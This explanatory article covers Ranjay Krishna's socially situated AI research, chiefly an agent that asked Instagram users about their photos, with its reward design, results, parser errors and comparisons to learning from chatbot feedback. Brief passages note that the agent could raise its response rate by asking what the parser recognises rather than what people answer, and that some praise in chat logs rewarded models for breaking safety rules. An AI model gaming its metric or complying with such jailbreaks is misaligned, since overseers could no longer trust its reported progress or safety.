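# Ranjay Krishna on socially situated AI that learns from human interaction

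## Why should an AI learn by asking people?

Socially situated AI is an approach to machine learning in which an AI agent asks people for new information and learns how to ask from whether and how they reply. The computer scientist Ranjay Krishna developed it with colleagues at Stanford University and tried it on Instagram. In his 2023 lecture *The challenge with interacting with models*, Krishna illustrates the idea with a photo of an elephant. The agent comments, "What is in front of the elephant?", and the person who posted the photo replies "that's a rhinoceros", with a smiley. The reply gives the agent's vision model, which answers questions about photos, an example of a rhinoceros to train on. It also gives the agent a little evidence that people will answer questions of that sort.

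Krishna took his doctorate at Stanford in 2021 under Fei-Fei Li and Michael Bernstein. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Washington and, according to its electrical and computer engineering department (UW ECE, 2026), directs the PRIOR team at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which he wrote with Li, Bernstein and others for the journal PNAS, describes an agent that spent eight months asking strangers on Instagram about their photos. The study tested whether the agent could teach its vision model things missing from the original training data while also learning which questions people will answer, and the agent improved at both.

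### The locked room

Most vision models of the time learned by supervised training, in which people label images by hand and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The ImageNet dataset needed 14 million labels, many for facts as simple as whether a picture contains a chair. Krishna and colleagues point out that such facts are awkward to collect, because they are so simple that writing them down is tedious and so obvious to the photographer that captions rarely mention them. Many volunteer labelling projects have failed as a result.

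Krishna and colleagues compare this kind of training to locking an agent alone in a room with a stack of books. They cite the philosopher Frank Jackson, whose 1982 thought experiment describes a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Jackson used it to draw a conclusion about conscious experience, but the comparison here is only about which concepts an agent can learn. If a concept is in none of the books, the agent cannot acquire it, however long it studies. Scraping text and images from the web gives the agent more books, but still no way to learn what they leave out.

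Datasets also go out of date. In his lecture, Krishna compares the telephones and computers in a standard image dataset with the ones people use now. He also shows AirPods and a newly discovered salamander, which the older datasets could not have contained.

The argument so far is hard to dispute, but it shows only that an agent needs some source of information about the outside world, which could be a camera or a fresh download of the web. To argue that the source should be people, Krishna turns to child development. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children acquire concepts in dialogue with people who know more than they do. Krishna's dissertation, *Visual intelligence through human learning*, starts from the same observation about adults, that we "ask one another for clarification when we encounter new concepts".

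The analogy with children is fairly weak evidence, because it shows that asking works for one kind of learner but not whether a machine needs to do the same. The Instagram agent was also not much like a child, who questions the same few adults for years and takes correction from them. The agent asked each of a great many strangers a single question. Krishna acknowledges in his lecture that it made no use of corrections, and gives the example of a person who, asked what the cat is doing, replies "You mean the goat?"

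A better reason for an AI to ask people is that they have tacit knowledge. The owner of a photo often knows what the table is made of or whether the dish is vegetarian, and may be the only one who does.

### People are not oracles

Machine learning already had a method for asking, called active learning. The model selects which examples to have labelled, usually the ones where its predictions are least certain. If it recognises dogs reliably but not deer, it requests labels for deer rather than dogs. Formally, a model V maps inputs X to answers Y, and the learner picks a sequence of labelling requests to raise V's accuracy with as few requests as possible.

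The scheme depends on someone answering the AI's requests. Researchers usually assume an oracle, a labeller who answers every request, and many experiments involve no real person. Krishna and colleagues regard this assumption as the flaw in the approach once it is used outside the laboratory. Earlier studies of how people teach robots and other learning systems had found that users dislike providing endless labels, and on a social network nobody is obliged to reply to the agent.

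Krishna told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people are often not the "earnest respondents" one would like them to be. His examples of questions that get no answer include "Is that food?", presumably because it is dull, and "How many branches are there?", which would be a chore to answer. Phrasing also affects whether people answer. The institute's article *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent looking at a person beside an unfamiliar four-legged animal. If the agent asks "What type of animal is that?", it may get no answer, or the joke that it's a human. People seem to enjoy correcting a wrong guess, so "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get "No, that's a deer."

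The questions a model needs answered tend to differ from the ones people are willing to answer. Anyone can answer "What color is the grass?", but the model learns nothing from it. Krishna's opposite example is a question about which hand someone sitting behind an elephant's guide is holding up to their eyes. The answer might teach the model something, but hardly anyone would bother to work out the question. Active learning tends to choose questions like the second because the model is most uncertain about hard ones. The central claim of the 2022 paper is therefore that an agent among real people has to learn how to ask at the same time as it learns what to ask.

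Reinforcement learning is the obvious tool. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that brought higher rewards. Here each action is a question, and the reward reflects how much the vision model could learn and how likely people are to reply. Krishna and colleagues treat ordinary active learning as the special case in which people's willingness to reply has zero weight.

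But reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience. Almost every possible sequence of words is nonsense, and Krishna and colleagues estimate that an agent would need hundreds of millions of interactions to find the few questions that are both useful and welcome. People would abandon it long before then. Earlier systems that learned from people avoided this problem by relying on explicit human labels or by working in games and simulations with a few dozen possible moves. An agent on Instagram can do neither, so it has to learn which questions to ask before people lose patience with it.

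### From ELIA to interaction-centric AI

The idea predates the PNAS paper by about four years. *Engagement Learning* (2018), a poster at a conference on user interfaces, introduced an agent called ELIA (Engagement Learning Interaction Agent) that asked Instagram users about their photos. The poster describes a trade-off between the "knowledge value" of a label, meaning what the AI needs, and its "engagement value", meaning what people care to talk about. ELIA got a response rate of 26%. This shows that strangers will answer a machine fairly often, but the rate can't be compared directly with the 2022 figures, which count only replies that contained the information the agent asked for.

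By 2021 the name had become "socially situated learning", and the work made up half of Krishna's dissertation. The other half dealt with scene graphs, which describe an image as a set of objects and the relations between them, so that a model can recognise new combinations of things it already knows. Socially situated learning complements this by letting the model ask people about things it doesn't know.

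In the 2023 lecture, Krishna argues more broadly that the field should move to "interaction-centric" AI. He describes decades of "model-centric" AI, in which researchers hold the dataset fixed and compete to build a more accurate model. More recently, "data-centric" AI has focused on learning more from fewer examples, typically through active learning. Interaction-centric AI would put a person inside the training cycle and judge a model by whether it is useful for new goals, sometimes ones the user sets. Developers would expect inputs the model has never seen and let it keep improving as people use it.

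Krishna is also somewhat surprised by how closely ChatGPT's training resembles this approach. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on examples written by people, trained a second model to score its outputs, and then used those scores for reinforcement learning. The main difference is that OpenAI's raters were in effect a paid oracle, employed to rank outputs, while the Instagram agent relied on whatever responses strangers chose to give and used their silence as information.

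### The objection from web-scale training

An obvious objection is that AI models now have less need to ask strangers questions. The question-asking part of the 2022 system started from Visual Genome, a dataset of 108,000 images and 1.7 million questions. Today's models train on a large share of everything people have put online, and they can search for what they don't know.

Some of the best evidence on this point comes from *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), on which Krishna is the last author. The team built a dataset called LiveVQA from news articles, YouTube videos and academic papers that appeared between April 2024 and May 2025. For the simpler questions, a model has to identify something in an image, such as a person, place or event. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, got 16.5% of them right. A text search tool did not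 help (15.6%), probably because it is hard to type a query about something you can't name. With a tool that searched by image, the score rose to 33.4%.

The locked-room argument held up fairly well in 2025, even allowing for how the test was made. Fu and colleagues had removed questions that half of a small panel of strong models could answer, and GPT-4.1 was on the panel. The argument has held up less well since. *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026), which describes a system for searching with images, reports new results on LiveVQA. GPT-5.5 scored 73.0% without tools and 90.3% as a search agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% and 88.0%. Some of the improvement without tools may come from training data that now covers the events, but part of the objection is that a model released a year later will have been trained on text about them.

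Models still fail most questions on some harder tests of visual recognition and search. For *FIKA-Bench*, Li and Peng (2026) collected 311 images of things like particular aircraft variants, plants and museum pieces, keeping only those that strong models had failed to identify from memory. The best system, which used no tools, scored 25.1%. Search and image tools raised the score of one large model, Qwen3.5, only from 18.3% to 19.0%, as the agents tended to retrieve the wrong object or misjudge what they saw. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) requires models to connect details across several images and searches, and the best of 16 models fully solved 26.47% of its tasks. These scores come from deliberately difficult questions. When Li and Peng screened 911 categories from six standard datasets with three models, the models consistently got only 52 wrong.

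None of these tests quite shows whether a model needs to ask people, because every answer in LiveVQA and FIKA-Bench is on the web. Fu and colleagues included a test question only if a person with a browser could answer it within ten minutes, and Li and Peng required a supporting web page for each item. The benchmarks measure how well models search, which is improving. But better search won't help a model learn something nobody has published, such as what is in the stew or whose dog that is.

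The case for an AI learning by asking people is narrower than it was in 2022. Asking strangers now seems a poor way to teach a model what a rhinoceros looks like, and a current model could probably answer many of the Instagram agent's questions, such as the colour of a vase, from the image alone. But asking still has no obvious substitute when the AI needs to learn something that only the person using it knows.

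The model also has to retain the answers it gets. The 2022 agent did so by retraining its vision model on the replies. Fu and colleagues also tried retraining, using small open models and new facts from LiveVQA. The models learned the facts quickly, and the best version gained 4.2 points on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, but the score on a test of visual perception fell from 65.80% to 58.16%. An agent that keeps learning from people might do better to store what they tell it and look it up later.

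In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, the neuroscientists Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) give a reason for AI to learn with people that does not depend on missing facts. Their paper, which does not cite the Instagram work, is about how future robots should learn. A system trained on ever more human data may be limited to what humans already know and can express. Learning alone, by trial and error in the physical world, might remove that limit, but could produce strategies that nobody can follow. The three favour learning alongside people, as a footballer can learn to pass only with a teammate there to receive the ball. They hypothesise that a robot trained this way would come to share people's understanding of the world, including their norms, and would be easier to trust. They offer no experiment, and concede that the approach is "still largely unexplored" and may not prove feasible.

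Krishna's recent work has mostly gone in another direction. In *Ranjay Krishna on Why Robots Still Fail in the Real World* (2026), an interview for the podcast Automated, he described a "big bet on simulation". His team has generated about 230,000 virtual environments for training robots, partly because collecting data from people is slow and requires teaching them to move in unnatural ways. He does not expect simulation to be enough, though. He wants robots to learn from their mistakes in the real world, and he wants people to be able to show a robot at home how to hold or clean an unusual object they own. The locked-room argument applies to a single household here, because no dataset or web page contains what the robot needs to learn. In Krishna's example, the owner decides to give the lesson and the robot watches, and he thinks even that is still far off.

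## How does the agent decide what to ask?

The Instagram agent learns to choose questions by weighing two scores. One predicts whether the person will give an informative answer, and the other measures how unsure the vision model is about the answer. Both scores change as replies come in, so the agent works in a loop, which Krishna illustrates in his lecture with a photo of some deer.

### One photo through the loop

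In the example, a user named Sarah has posted the photo with the caption "Found these little ones outside my apartment." The agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing what to ask, takes the photo and produces the question "How many animals are here?" Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, look at the question beside the photo and reject it if it seems rude or problematic. If they approve it, the agent posts it as a comment.

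Sarah might write "I see 2", or "Those are deer", or nothing. A program called the response parser decides whether her reply answers the question and, if so, which words are the answer. If she writes "I see 2", the question gets a score of +1, and the photo, the question and the answer "2" become a training example. If she writes "Those are deer" or nothing, the question gets −1, because she hasn't given a number. "Those are deer" could have taught the vision model something, but the agent has no way to use an answer to a question it didn't ask.

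The agent then retrains the vision model on the enlarged dataset and uses the new successes and failures to update the interaction reward, which predicts who will answer what. It also adjusts the policy towards questions that now score well, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step. The agent retrains in batches, which Krishna told Stanford HAI it does "every once in a while", and it then asks different questions because of what it has learned. For example, another question about deer is less useful once the vision model recognises them reliably.

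### The formal set-up

Krishna and colleagues describe the agent's surroundings with a set of states S and a set of possible interactions A. On Instagram, a state is a new photo together with the reply to the previous question, and A contains every question the agent could post. A transition rule P gives the probability of each next state, which includes people's reactions.

In this problem the value of a question also depends on what the vision model already knows. The formal definition therefore uses a larger "metastate", which combines the environment, the data collected so far (D) and the current vision model (V):

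S̄ = S × D × V

After the agent takes action a at time t, the new interaction joins the data and the vision model trains again:

D(t+1) = D(t) ∪ {a(t), s(t+1)}

V(t+1) = train(D(t+1))

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, where the reward at each step is

R = α·R_interaction + (1−α)·R_knowledge, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The knowledge reward is the vision model's uncertainty about the answer, which the agent can calculate before anyone replies. The interaction reward comes from a classifier that takes a photo and a question and returns a number between 0 and 1. It is trained on past interactions, labelled by whether they yielded new information. Krishna and colleagues borrow the idea from sociologists' nonreactive measures, which infer people's preferences from their behaviour instead of asking for ratings. Since the agent approaches each person only once,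 the classifier learns what Instagram users in general tend to answer, not what any individual does.

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary active learning, while setting it to 1 makes the agent choose questions only to get replies, whether or not it learns from them.

In the formalism, the policy takes the whole metastate as input, but the policy used on Instagram takes only the photo. It has no direct information about which concepts the vision model has mastered since the last update. It adjusts to those changes only through training, when questions about those concepts start to receive a lower knowledge reward.

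### A worked example

Some invented scores make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the agent has three candidate questions about Krishna's elephant photo. (The real policy doesn't compare a list of candidates, but its training pushes it towards whatever scores highest.)

| Question | Interaction | Knowledge | R at α = 1 | R at α = 0 | R at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What color is the grass?" | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.35 |
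| The long question about a left or right hand | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | **0.9** | 0.475 |
| "What is in front of the elephant?" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | **0.65** |

The agent asks about the grass if it chooses questions only by the chance of a reply, and about the hand if it chooses only by uncertainty. With equal weights on both, the elephant question, which is the right choice, scores highest by a comfortable margin.

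Now suppose people answer the elephant question often enough for the vision model to learn what a rhinoceros looks like, and the question's knowledge score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. At α = 0.5, its total drops to 0.35. The question about the hand then has the highest total, 0.475, even though hardly anyone will answer it.

This happens because the formula adds the two rewards. A high enough knowledge score can make up for an interaction score near zero, even though the agent learns nothing from a question that gets no reply. Multiplying the scores would avoid the problem, because the elephant question would then score highest at 0.10, followed by the grass question at 0.06 and the hand question at 0.045. Changing α doesn't help much, because no value makes the agent go back to the elephant question. It picks the grass question when α is above about 0.59 and the hand question when α is below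 that.

More unanswered attempts wouldn't correct the choice either. The hand question's interaction score is already 0.05, so further failures can lower its total by at most 0.025, while its knowledge score stays high because no answers arrive. Krishna and colleagues don't discuss this case. It is an inference from their formula and doesn't show that the Instagram agent got stuck this way. The agent saw a new photo each time, and its response rate rose over the experiment. But adding the two scores works well only while enough questions score highly on both, and the agent uses those up first.

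### Why not choose the question word by word?

The obvious way to build the policy, having it write a question one word at a time and rewarding the result, requires searching a huge number of word strings. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10²¹ possible strings as long as the seven-word question "What is in front of the elephant?", and nearly all of them are gibberish. The agent also gets a single reward for the whole string, so when nobody replies it can't tell which word was at fault. And because the useful questions change as the vision model improves, the agent has to repeat the search.

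Krishna's slides include two questions produced by such a search, "What umbrella is upside blue?" and "Where did animals from there on top of sky?" Questions like these don't get useful replies, so the agent has even less to learn from and its next questions are no better. Krishna's team built a comparison agent this way, and it became incoherent despite an extra reward for grammatical language.

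The team's solution relies on people saying only a tiny fraction of what they could say. A few words account for most language use, and social conventions make many exchanges predictable. If a model can learn a compact representation of the questions people ask, the agent can search that instead of all possible sentences.

The method came from an earlier paper, *Information Maximizing Visual Question Generation* (2019), in which Krishna, Bernstein and Fei-Fei wanted to stop question generators from falling back on safe, generic questions such as "What is in this picture?" They trained a network to compress a photo and the expected answer into 100 numbers, from which a decoder had to write the question. Other parts of the network had to recover the photo and the answer from the same numbers, so the numbers had to include information about the question's subject and the kind of answer expected.

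An agent that already knows the answer has no reason to ask. So the three also trained a second encoder, which received only the category of the answer, such as colour, material or object, to match the first encoder's output. They tested the model on 1,000 photos from the web, and its questions uncovered 80 objects, 40 attributes, 17 colours and 8 materials that were new to it.

The Instagram agent uses a representation of this kind with 500 numbers. The policy turns a photo into a point in this space, and the decoder turns the point into words. Krishna's team trained the decoder on questions written by people and then froze it, so only the policy changed during the experiment. Any point the policy chooses should therefore produce something like a normal question. The agent learns what to ask without having to relearn English, and each reward applies to one choice instead of a string of words.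 A list of numbers is also easier to improve gradually than a sentence, because numbers can be adjusted by small amounts, while changing a sentence means replacing whole words.

Because the decoder is frozen, the agent can't ask questions using words that weren't already in the decoder's vocabulary. It can still pick up a new word from a reply, and the vision model can learn to use it as an answer. For example, the agent can ask what someone has in their ears and learn that they are AirPods, but it can't then ask the next person whether theirs are AirPods too.

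### What the parser gets wrong

Everything the agent learns from people passes through the response parser, and Instagram replies are hard to parse. In one example from Krishna and colleagues, a person who was asked whether someone in a photo was wearing a life vest wrote "Ahahah not at all ! She is wearing a big coat". In another, a person who was asked what a dog's tail was resting on replied "it's a public restroom".

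The parser is a small version of BERT, a language model from Google, which the team fine-tuned on 50,000 replies annotated by crowd workers. According to Krishna's slides, 27% of the replies it accepts contain no answer, and it misses a third of the replies that do contain one (a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.67). The slides give the same precision and recall for picking out the words that make up the answer.

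If 60 out of 100 replies contained an answer, the parser would, at those rates, find about 40 of them and wrongly accept another 15. The total of 55 is close to the true number, so the errors would not distort the overall response rate much. They would do more harm to the training data, since over a quarter of the new examples would be wrong.

Parser errors affect both rewards. When the parser accepts a reply that isn't an answer, the interaction reward goes up for a question that failed. The vision model also trains on a false label and may become confident in it. If it does, the knowledge reward falls and the agent stops asking about something it still has wrong. When the parser misses a real answer, the agent treats a willing person as unwilling. The vision model learns nothing from the reply and stays uncertain, so the knowledge reward stays high for a question that people have already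 answered.

If the errors were random, they would mostly slow the agent down, because it could average them out over its many interactions. Systematic errors would be worse. For example, a parser that tended to miss chatty replies would steer the agent towards questions that get terse ones, whatever people preferred to talk about. The slides give no breakdown by type of reply, and Krishna lists "How noisy can our reward models be?" as an open question.

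### ChatGPT and learning from real conversations

Krishna compares his agent's training with ChatGPT's by going through the steps for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited. He likens OpenAI's human-written examples to the Visual Genome questions his system started from, and OpenAI's reward model to the two rewards in his own system.

The similarity is weakest in the rewards. OpenAI's reward model predicts what people will approve of, so it is a fair counterpart to the interaction reward. It has no equivalent of the knowledge reward, because OpenAI was not training the model to find out what it didn't know. Krishna lists other differences. Besides relying on strangers' reactions instead of rankings, his team used much smaller models and alternated several times between reinforcement learning and retraining the rewards.

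Since then, several groups have tried to train language models on the reactions of ordinary users, which brings chatbots closer to Krishna's approach. Their main source is WildChat, a set of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, but 26.51% repeated a request with a correction or added detail.

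Jin's team, most of them at Meta, used these corrections to train Llama-3.1-8B. The model rewrote the answer the user had complained about and was trained to prefer the rewrite. A second method summarised each user's tastes from past conversations and used an existing reward model to rank 64 candidate answers by those tastes. The second method produced the best-known result, a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. That result depends heavily on the existing reward model, so it is weak evidence for learning from complaints. The rewriting method did raise average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. The team also had to filter the data for quality because real conversations are noisy.

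Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how probable each word of the original answer would have been. For each word the training signal is

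log [ probability given the complaint / probability without it ]

Words that become less likely in hindsight, such as "water is wet", get a negative score, and training makes them rarer. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing. By contrast, the Instagram agent counts an irrelevant reply as a failure.

The gains on real conversations were small. After training on 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 interactions), Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Those conversations came from a subset of roughly 3% of WildChat that other researchers had selected because the users gave feedback. After training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the model reached only 50.7, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

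Both teams worked from old logs, so the users were reacting to answers from OpenAI's models and not from the model in training. The Instagram agent learned from reactions to its own questions, and also from silence. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs a next message, so it gets no signal about the last answer when a user gives up and leaves.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report the least encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini to find the turns containing feedback. Its precision was 61.1% and its recall 35.9%, well below the figures for Krishna's parser. But the tasks differ, and spotting an answer to a known question is probably easier than spotting implied dissatisfaction.

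Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had disliked, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. Mistral-7B, trained on WildChat data, scored 6.32 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, when the rewrites used the complaints, and 5.77 when they didn't. On WildBench, where the questions are longer and harder, using the complaints lowered its score from 51.66 to 31.80. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes gets worse at following clear instructions.

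Even praise was an unreliable signal. In one of the two datasets Kleine Buening and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users encouraged it when it complied. The researchers warn that their method can't by itself tell this feedback from well-meant feedback. The Instagram agent was less exposed to it, as Stanford HAI notes, because the agent chose whom to question and users couldn't start a conversation with it.

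## What did eight months on Instagram show?

Over eight months, the share of the agent's questions that drew an informative reply rose from 22% to 33%. Its vision model's accuracy on a test of social media photos rose from 18.13% to 39.44%. To find out which parts of the design mattered, Krishna and colleagues also ran three other agents on Instagram. Each either got fewer replies over time or learned little from the replies it got.

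### Four agents

All four agents started with the same amount of data and trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The team allowed each at least 200,000 interactions, where an interaction is one question posted under one photo.

The full agent used both rewards. A second agent used only the knowledge reward, which makes it an ordinary active learner. Its method came from *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017), which tested it on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with an oracle that answered every question. There, the learner needed 40% fewer training examples to reach the usual accuracy. On Instagram, it had to get its answers from strangers instead of an oracle.

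A third agent used only the interaction reward. The fourth agent, the baseline, used both rewards but lacked the compact representation of questions and had to search the whole vocabulary. It also had an extra reward for grammatical language and could retrain the part that writes the questions, so it differed from the full agent in more than one way.

The team measured the informative response rate, which is the share of questions that got an answer, as classified by the response parser, and the vision model's accuracy on 50,104 test items. Each item paired a social media photo with a question and an answer collected from crowd workers.

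| Agent | Questions posted | Informative replies | Final response rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 236,000 | about 70,000 | 33% | 39.44% |
| Knowledge only | 274,893 | about 30,000 | 12.3% | 31.4%, levelling off |
| Interaction only | – | – | highest of the four | no improvement |
| Baseline | stopped early | – | 6% | no useful data |

(A dash marks a number that the paper's main text doesn't give.)

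The team also hired people to reword the agent's questions so that more users would reply, without changing what each question asked about. The reworded questions got a response rate of 37%, which Krishna and colleagues treat as a measure of average human skill at getting answers. The agent finished four percentage points lower. An agent could get more than 37%, though, because it can also choose what to ask about. The editors had to keep questions that are tedious to answer in any wording, such as one about the number of branches on a tree.

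### More replies, not better questions

The full agent beat the active learner by eight points of accuracy. The evidence suggests that it did so by getting more answers rather than by asking questions that taught it more. The full agent posted about 3.4 questions for every informative reply, while the active learner posted about 9.2. When Krishna and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of replies instead of the number of questions, the two agents improve at about the same rate. After 30,000 replies, the full agent was about as accurate as the active learner was at the end, and it then had another 40,000 replies to learn from.

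The active learner didn't do better per reply, which is a little surprising because it could ask about whatever the vision model's predictions were least certain on, while the full agent had to give up some of that freedom to keep people interested. One possible explanation is that hard questions get worse answers. The active learner drifted towards long questions that needed outside knowledge, such as "Are these tools designed for someone left handed or right handed?", and the owner of the photo may well have been guessing.

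The active learner fell behind because the people it asked could ignore it. Its questions were about as instructive as the full agent's, and with paid annotators who answer everything, it might have kept up. The experiment is therefore only limited evidence against active learning in general.

Replies alone aren't enough either. The interaction-only agent got more replies per question than any other agent, but it did so by settling on a few easy questions, like "What time of the day was this picture taken?" and "What color is the shirt?" Training on the replies made its vision model overfit until it answered only with times and colours.

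The baseline failed sooner. Its questions became incoherent, people stopped answering, and the team halted it when its response rate fell to 6%.

### Which questions grew and shrank

Krishna and colleagues sorted the full agent's questions by hand into 21 categories to see what it had learned about asking. They then used logistic regression to compare the odds of the agent asking a question from each category at the start and end of the deployment.

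The agent came to ask more questions about materials ("What are the light posts made of?"), existence ("Is that a bear?") and colour, and more that mention something recognisable in the photo ("What is in front of the teddy?"). It asked fewer about numbers ("How many cars are in the scene?"), actions ("What is the child doing?") and reasons ("Why is the man wearing gloves?"). Krishna and colleagues explain that the questions that became more common are easy to understand and answer, while the others take effort or have several acceptable answers. This fits earlier research showing that people on social networks prefer short, factual requests and avoid vague ones.

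Their explanation for the questions that mention a teddy or a wall is less convincing. They call it "social proof", a term from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who uses it mainly for people's tendency to copy others, but nobody is copying anyone here. A simpler explanation is that naming an object makes the question specific and shows that the person asking has looked at the photo.

The shift also had a downside for the vision model. As the agent moved away from questions about numbers, actions and reasons, it collected fewer examples of them, whether or not the model had mastered them. The agent learned to avoid questions like "How many animals are here?", the one in Krishna's deer example. Colour questions became more common even with the knowledge reward, although they were one of the two types that ruined the interaction-only agent. The knowledge reward seems to have slowed but not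 stopped the drift towards easy questions.

Hired annotators can fill gaps of this kind. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with Krishna as last author, presents a family of open models for images and video. To improve the models' counting, the team collected more than 650,000 queries about videos and had annotators click on the exact location of each object. This work is tedious, and strangers on Instagram probably wouldn't do it unpaid.

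### Did the vision model learn anything new?

The case for socially situated AI depends on the agent learning things that its original data lacked. Krishna and colleagues tested this by training on equal numbers of labels from two sources. Labels from existing datasets (Visual Genome and VQA, an earlier collection of questions about images) raised accuracy from 11.24% to 17.45%. Labels from the agent's own conversations raised it from 18.13% to 39.44%.

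The gap is large, but the test favours the Instagram data. All the test photos came from social media, so they resembled the Instagram training set but not the other one. Instagram photos differ from those in a research dataset in what they show and how they are taken. A model can improve a good deal by adapting to such photos and the answers that usually go with them, without learning any new concepts. Krishna and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that the agent can adapt "to the distribution of data encountered in their social environment". Elsewhere they go further and say the result shows that the agent acquired information missing from traditional datasets, which the comparison can't establish by itself.

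A more direct test would have picked out concepts that never appear in the original training data and scored the vision model on those alone. Krishna's dissertation, *Visual intelligence through human learning*, reports that the agent learned "hundreds of new concepts", but the main text of the 2022 paper gives no such count. The paper does show that people gave the agent some very specific information. One user identified a green vegetable as bok choy, another named a barn owl, and a third gave the Latin name of a flowering cherry. A fair number of these concepts were plausibly new to the model.

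The test may also have missed some of what the agent learned. Crowd workers supplied the answers, presumably from the photo alone, so the test couldn't measure knowledge that only the photo's owner had. For instance, when the agent asked whether a plane was commercial, the user confirmed it and added that the flight was from Amsterdam to Saint Martin. The argument for asking people is strongest for facts like that.

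### How firm are the numbers?

The abstract reports a 112% improvement in recognising new visual information. The accuracy figures in the text, 18.13% before and 39.44% after, give about 118%. The difference is too small to matter, and both percentages support Stanford HAI's statement that the agent "more than doubled" its ability. The vision model went from about 9,100 correct answers out of 50,104 to about 19,800, which means it still got about three in five wrong.

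The abstract also gives the agent's improvement over active learning as 25.6%. This figure is relative, since 39.44 is 25.6% more than 31.4. The two scores differ by eight percentage points.

Krishna and colleagues' response rates contain a more confusing inconsistency. One sentence gives final rates of 6% for the active-learning agent and 12.3% for the baseline, but two later passages reverse them, saying that the team halted the baseline at 6% and that the active learner dropped to 12.3%. The later passages are probably right, since they describe what the team did about the 6% rate. Still, an active learner whose rate fell to 12.3% over 274,893 questions should have received at least 33,800 informative replies, and the paper reports 30,000, or 10.9%. Perhaps 30,000 is a very rough rounding. On any of these figures, the active learner did far worse than the full agent.

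The experiment was larger than the abstract's figure of 236,000 interactions, which covers only the full agent. The active learner had another 274,893, so together they had about 511,000, not counting the other two agents.

Chance in the choice of test items can't explain the eight-point gap, because with 50,104 items the margin of error on each accuracy score is only about 0.4 points. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, since reinforcement learning can produce quite different results from a new random start. The main text doesn't report any repeated runs, and with one run per agent it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain in a second run, though repeating an eight-month deployment on real people would be a lot to ask.

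The main text also doesn't give the value of α, the weight on the interaction reward. The experiment compares the extremes, 0 and 1, with one unknown value between them. A different value might have worked better, and anyone trying to reproduce the result would have to guess which one to start with.

The rise in the response rate from 22% to 33% may overstate how much more willing people became to answer, because the same parser supplies the labels for the interaction reward and determines which replies count in the results. An agent could raise the rate by learning to ask questions whose answers the parser recognises, even if people were no more forthcoming. The accuracy result is a useful check because its test answers came from crowd workers, not the parser. It suggests that much of the improvement was real, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in the response rate was.

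### Old models and short conversations

These accuracies are out of date as measures of what AI can do. Krishna's slides cite a 2016 design for the vision model, and he points out that the project began before there were foundation models, the large general-purpose models now in common use. Clark and colleagues report that Molmo2-8B, a fairly small open model, scores 87.0% on VQA v2.0, a standard test of questions about everyday photos. The Instagram study used a different test, so 87.0% and 39.44% aren't directly comparable, but nobody would now build a vision model that started at 18%. The comparison between the four agents is less dated, because it depends more on how people respond to questions than on how good the model is.

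Some of what the Instagram users supplied would still help a current model. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), which tests models on questions that combine an image with outside knowledge, finds that identifying exactly what is in the image remains a critical bottleneck. A reply like "A Barn Owl" supplies the name, and models are much better at recalling facts about a thing once they have its name. The name was of limited help with fine visual details, which often appear only in pictures. When the researchers also supplied the relevant evidence, overall performance was 18% higher than with the name alone.

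Krishna names two limits in how the agent talked to people. One is that it didn't use corrections. The user who replied "You mean the goat?" to a question about a cat added, "It is trying to climb a tree." If the parser accepts that second sentence as an answer, the photo enters the training data still paired with a question about a cat, which could reinforce the mistake.

The agent also couldn't continue a conversation beyond one question and one reply. In another example on the slides, a user responds to a question with "What do you mean?", and the agent scores this as a failure, the same as silence. A person who asks that is still willing to talk and might have answered a second, clearer question.

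## Did the agent respect people's norms and consent?

Krishna and colleagues present their work as a step towards AI agents that "better respect norms in open social environments". Their main evidence is that the informative response rate rose, which they interpret as the agent increasingly understanding Instagram's unwritten rules. The rise shows that the agent learned which questions get answers, which is a weaker result than respect for norms. As for consent, the team told people that the questions came from a research project, but didn't mention AI until a message two days later.

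### Does a reply mean the question was welcome?

People usually learn a group's norms by noticing how others react to what they do. The agent's interaction reward imitates this process, since it depends on people's behaviour and not on ratings they might give out of politeness. Krishna and colleagues point out that the agent's final habits match the findings of earlier studies of online requests, although nobody programmed it to follow them.

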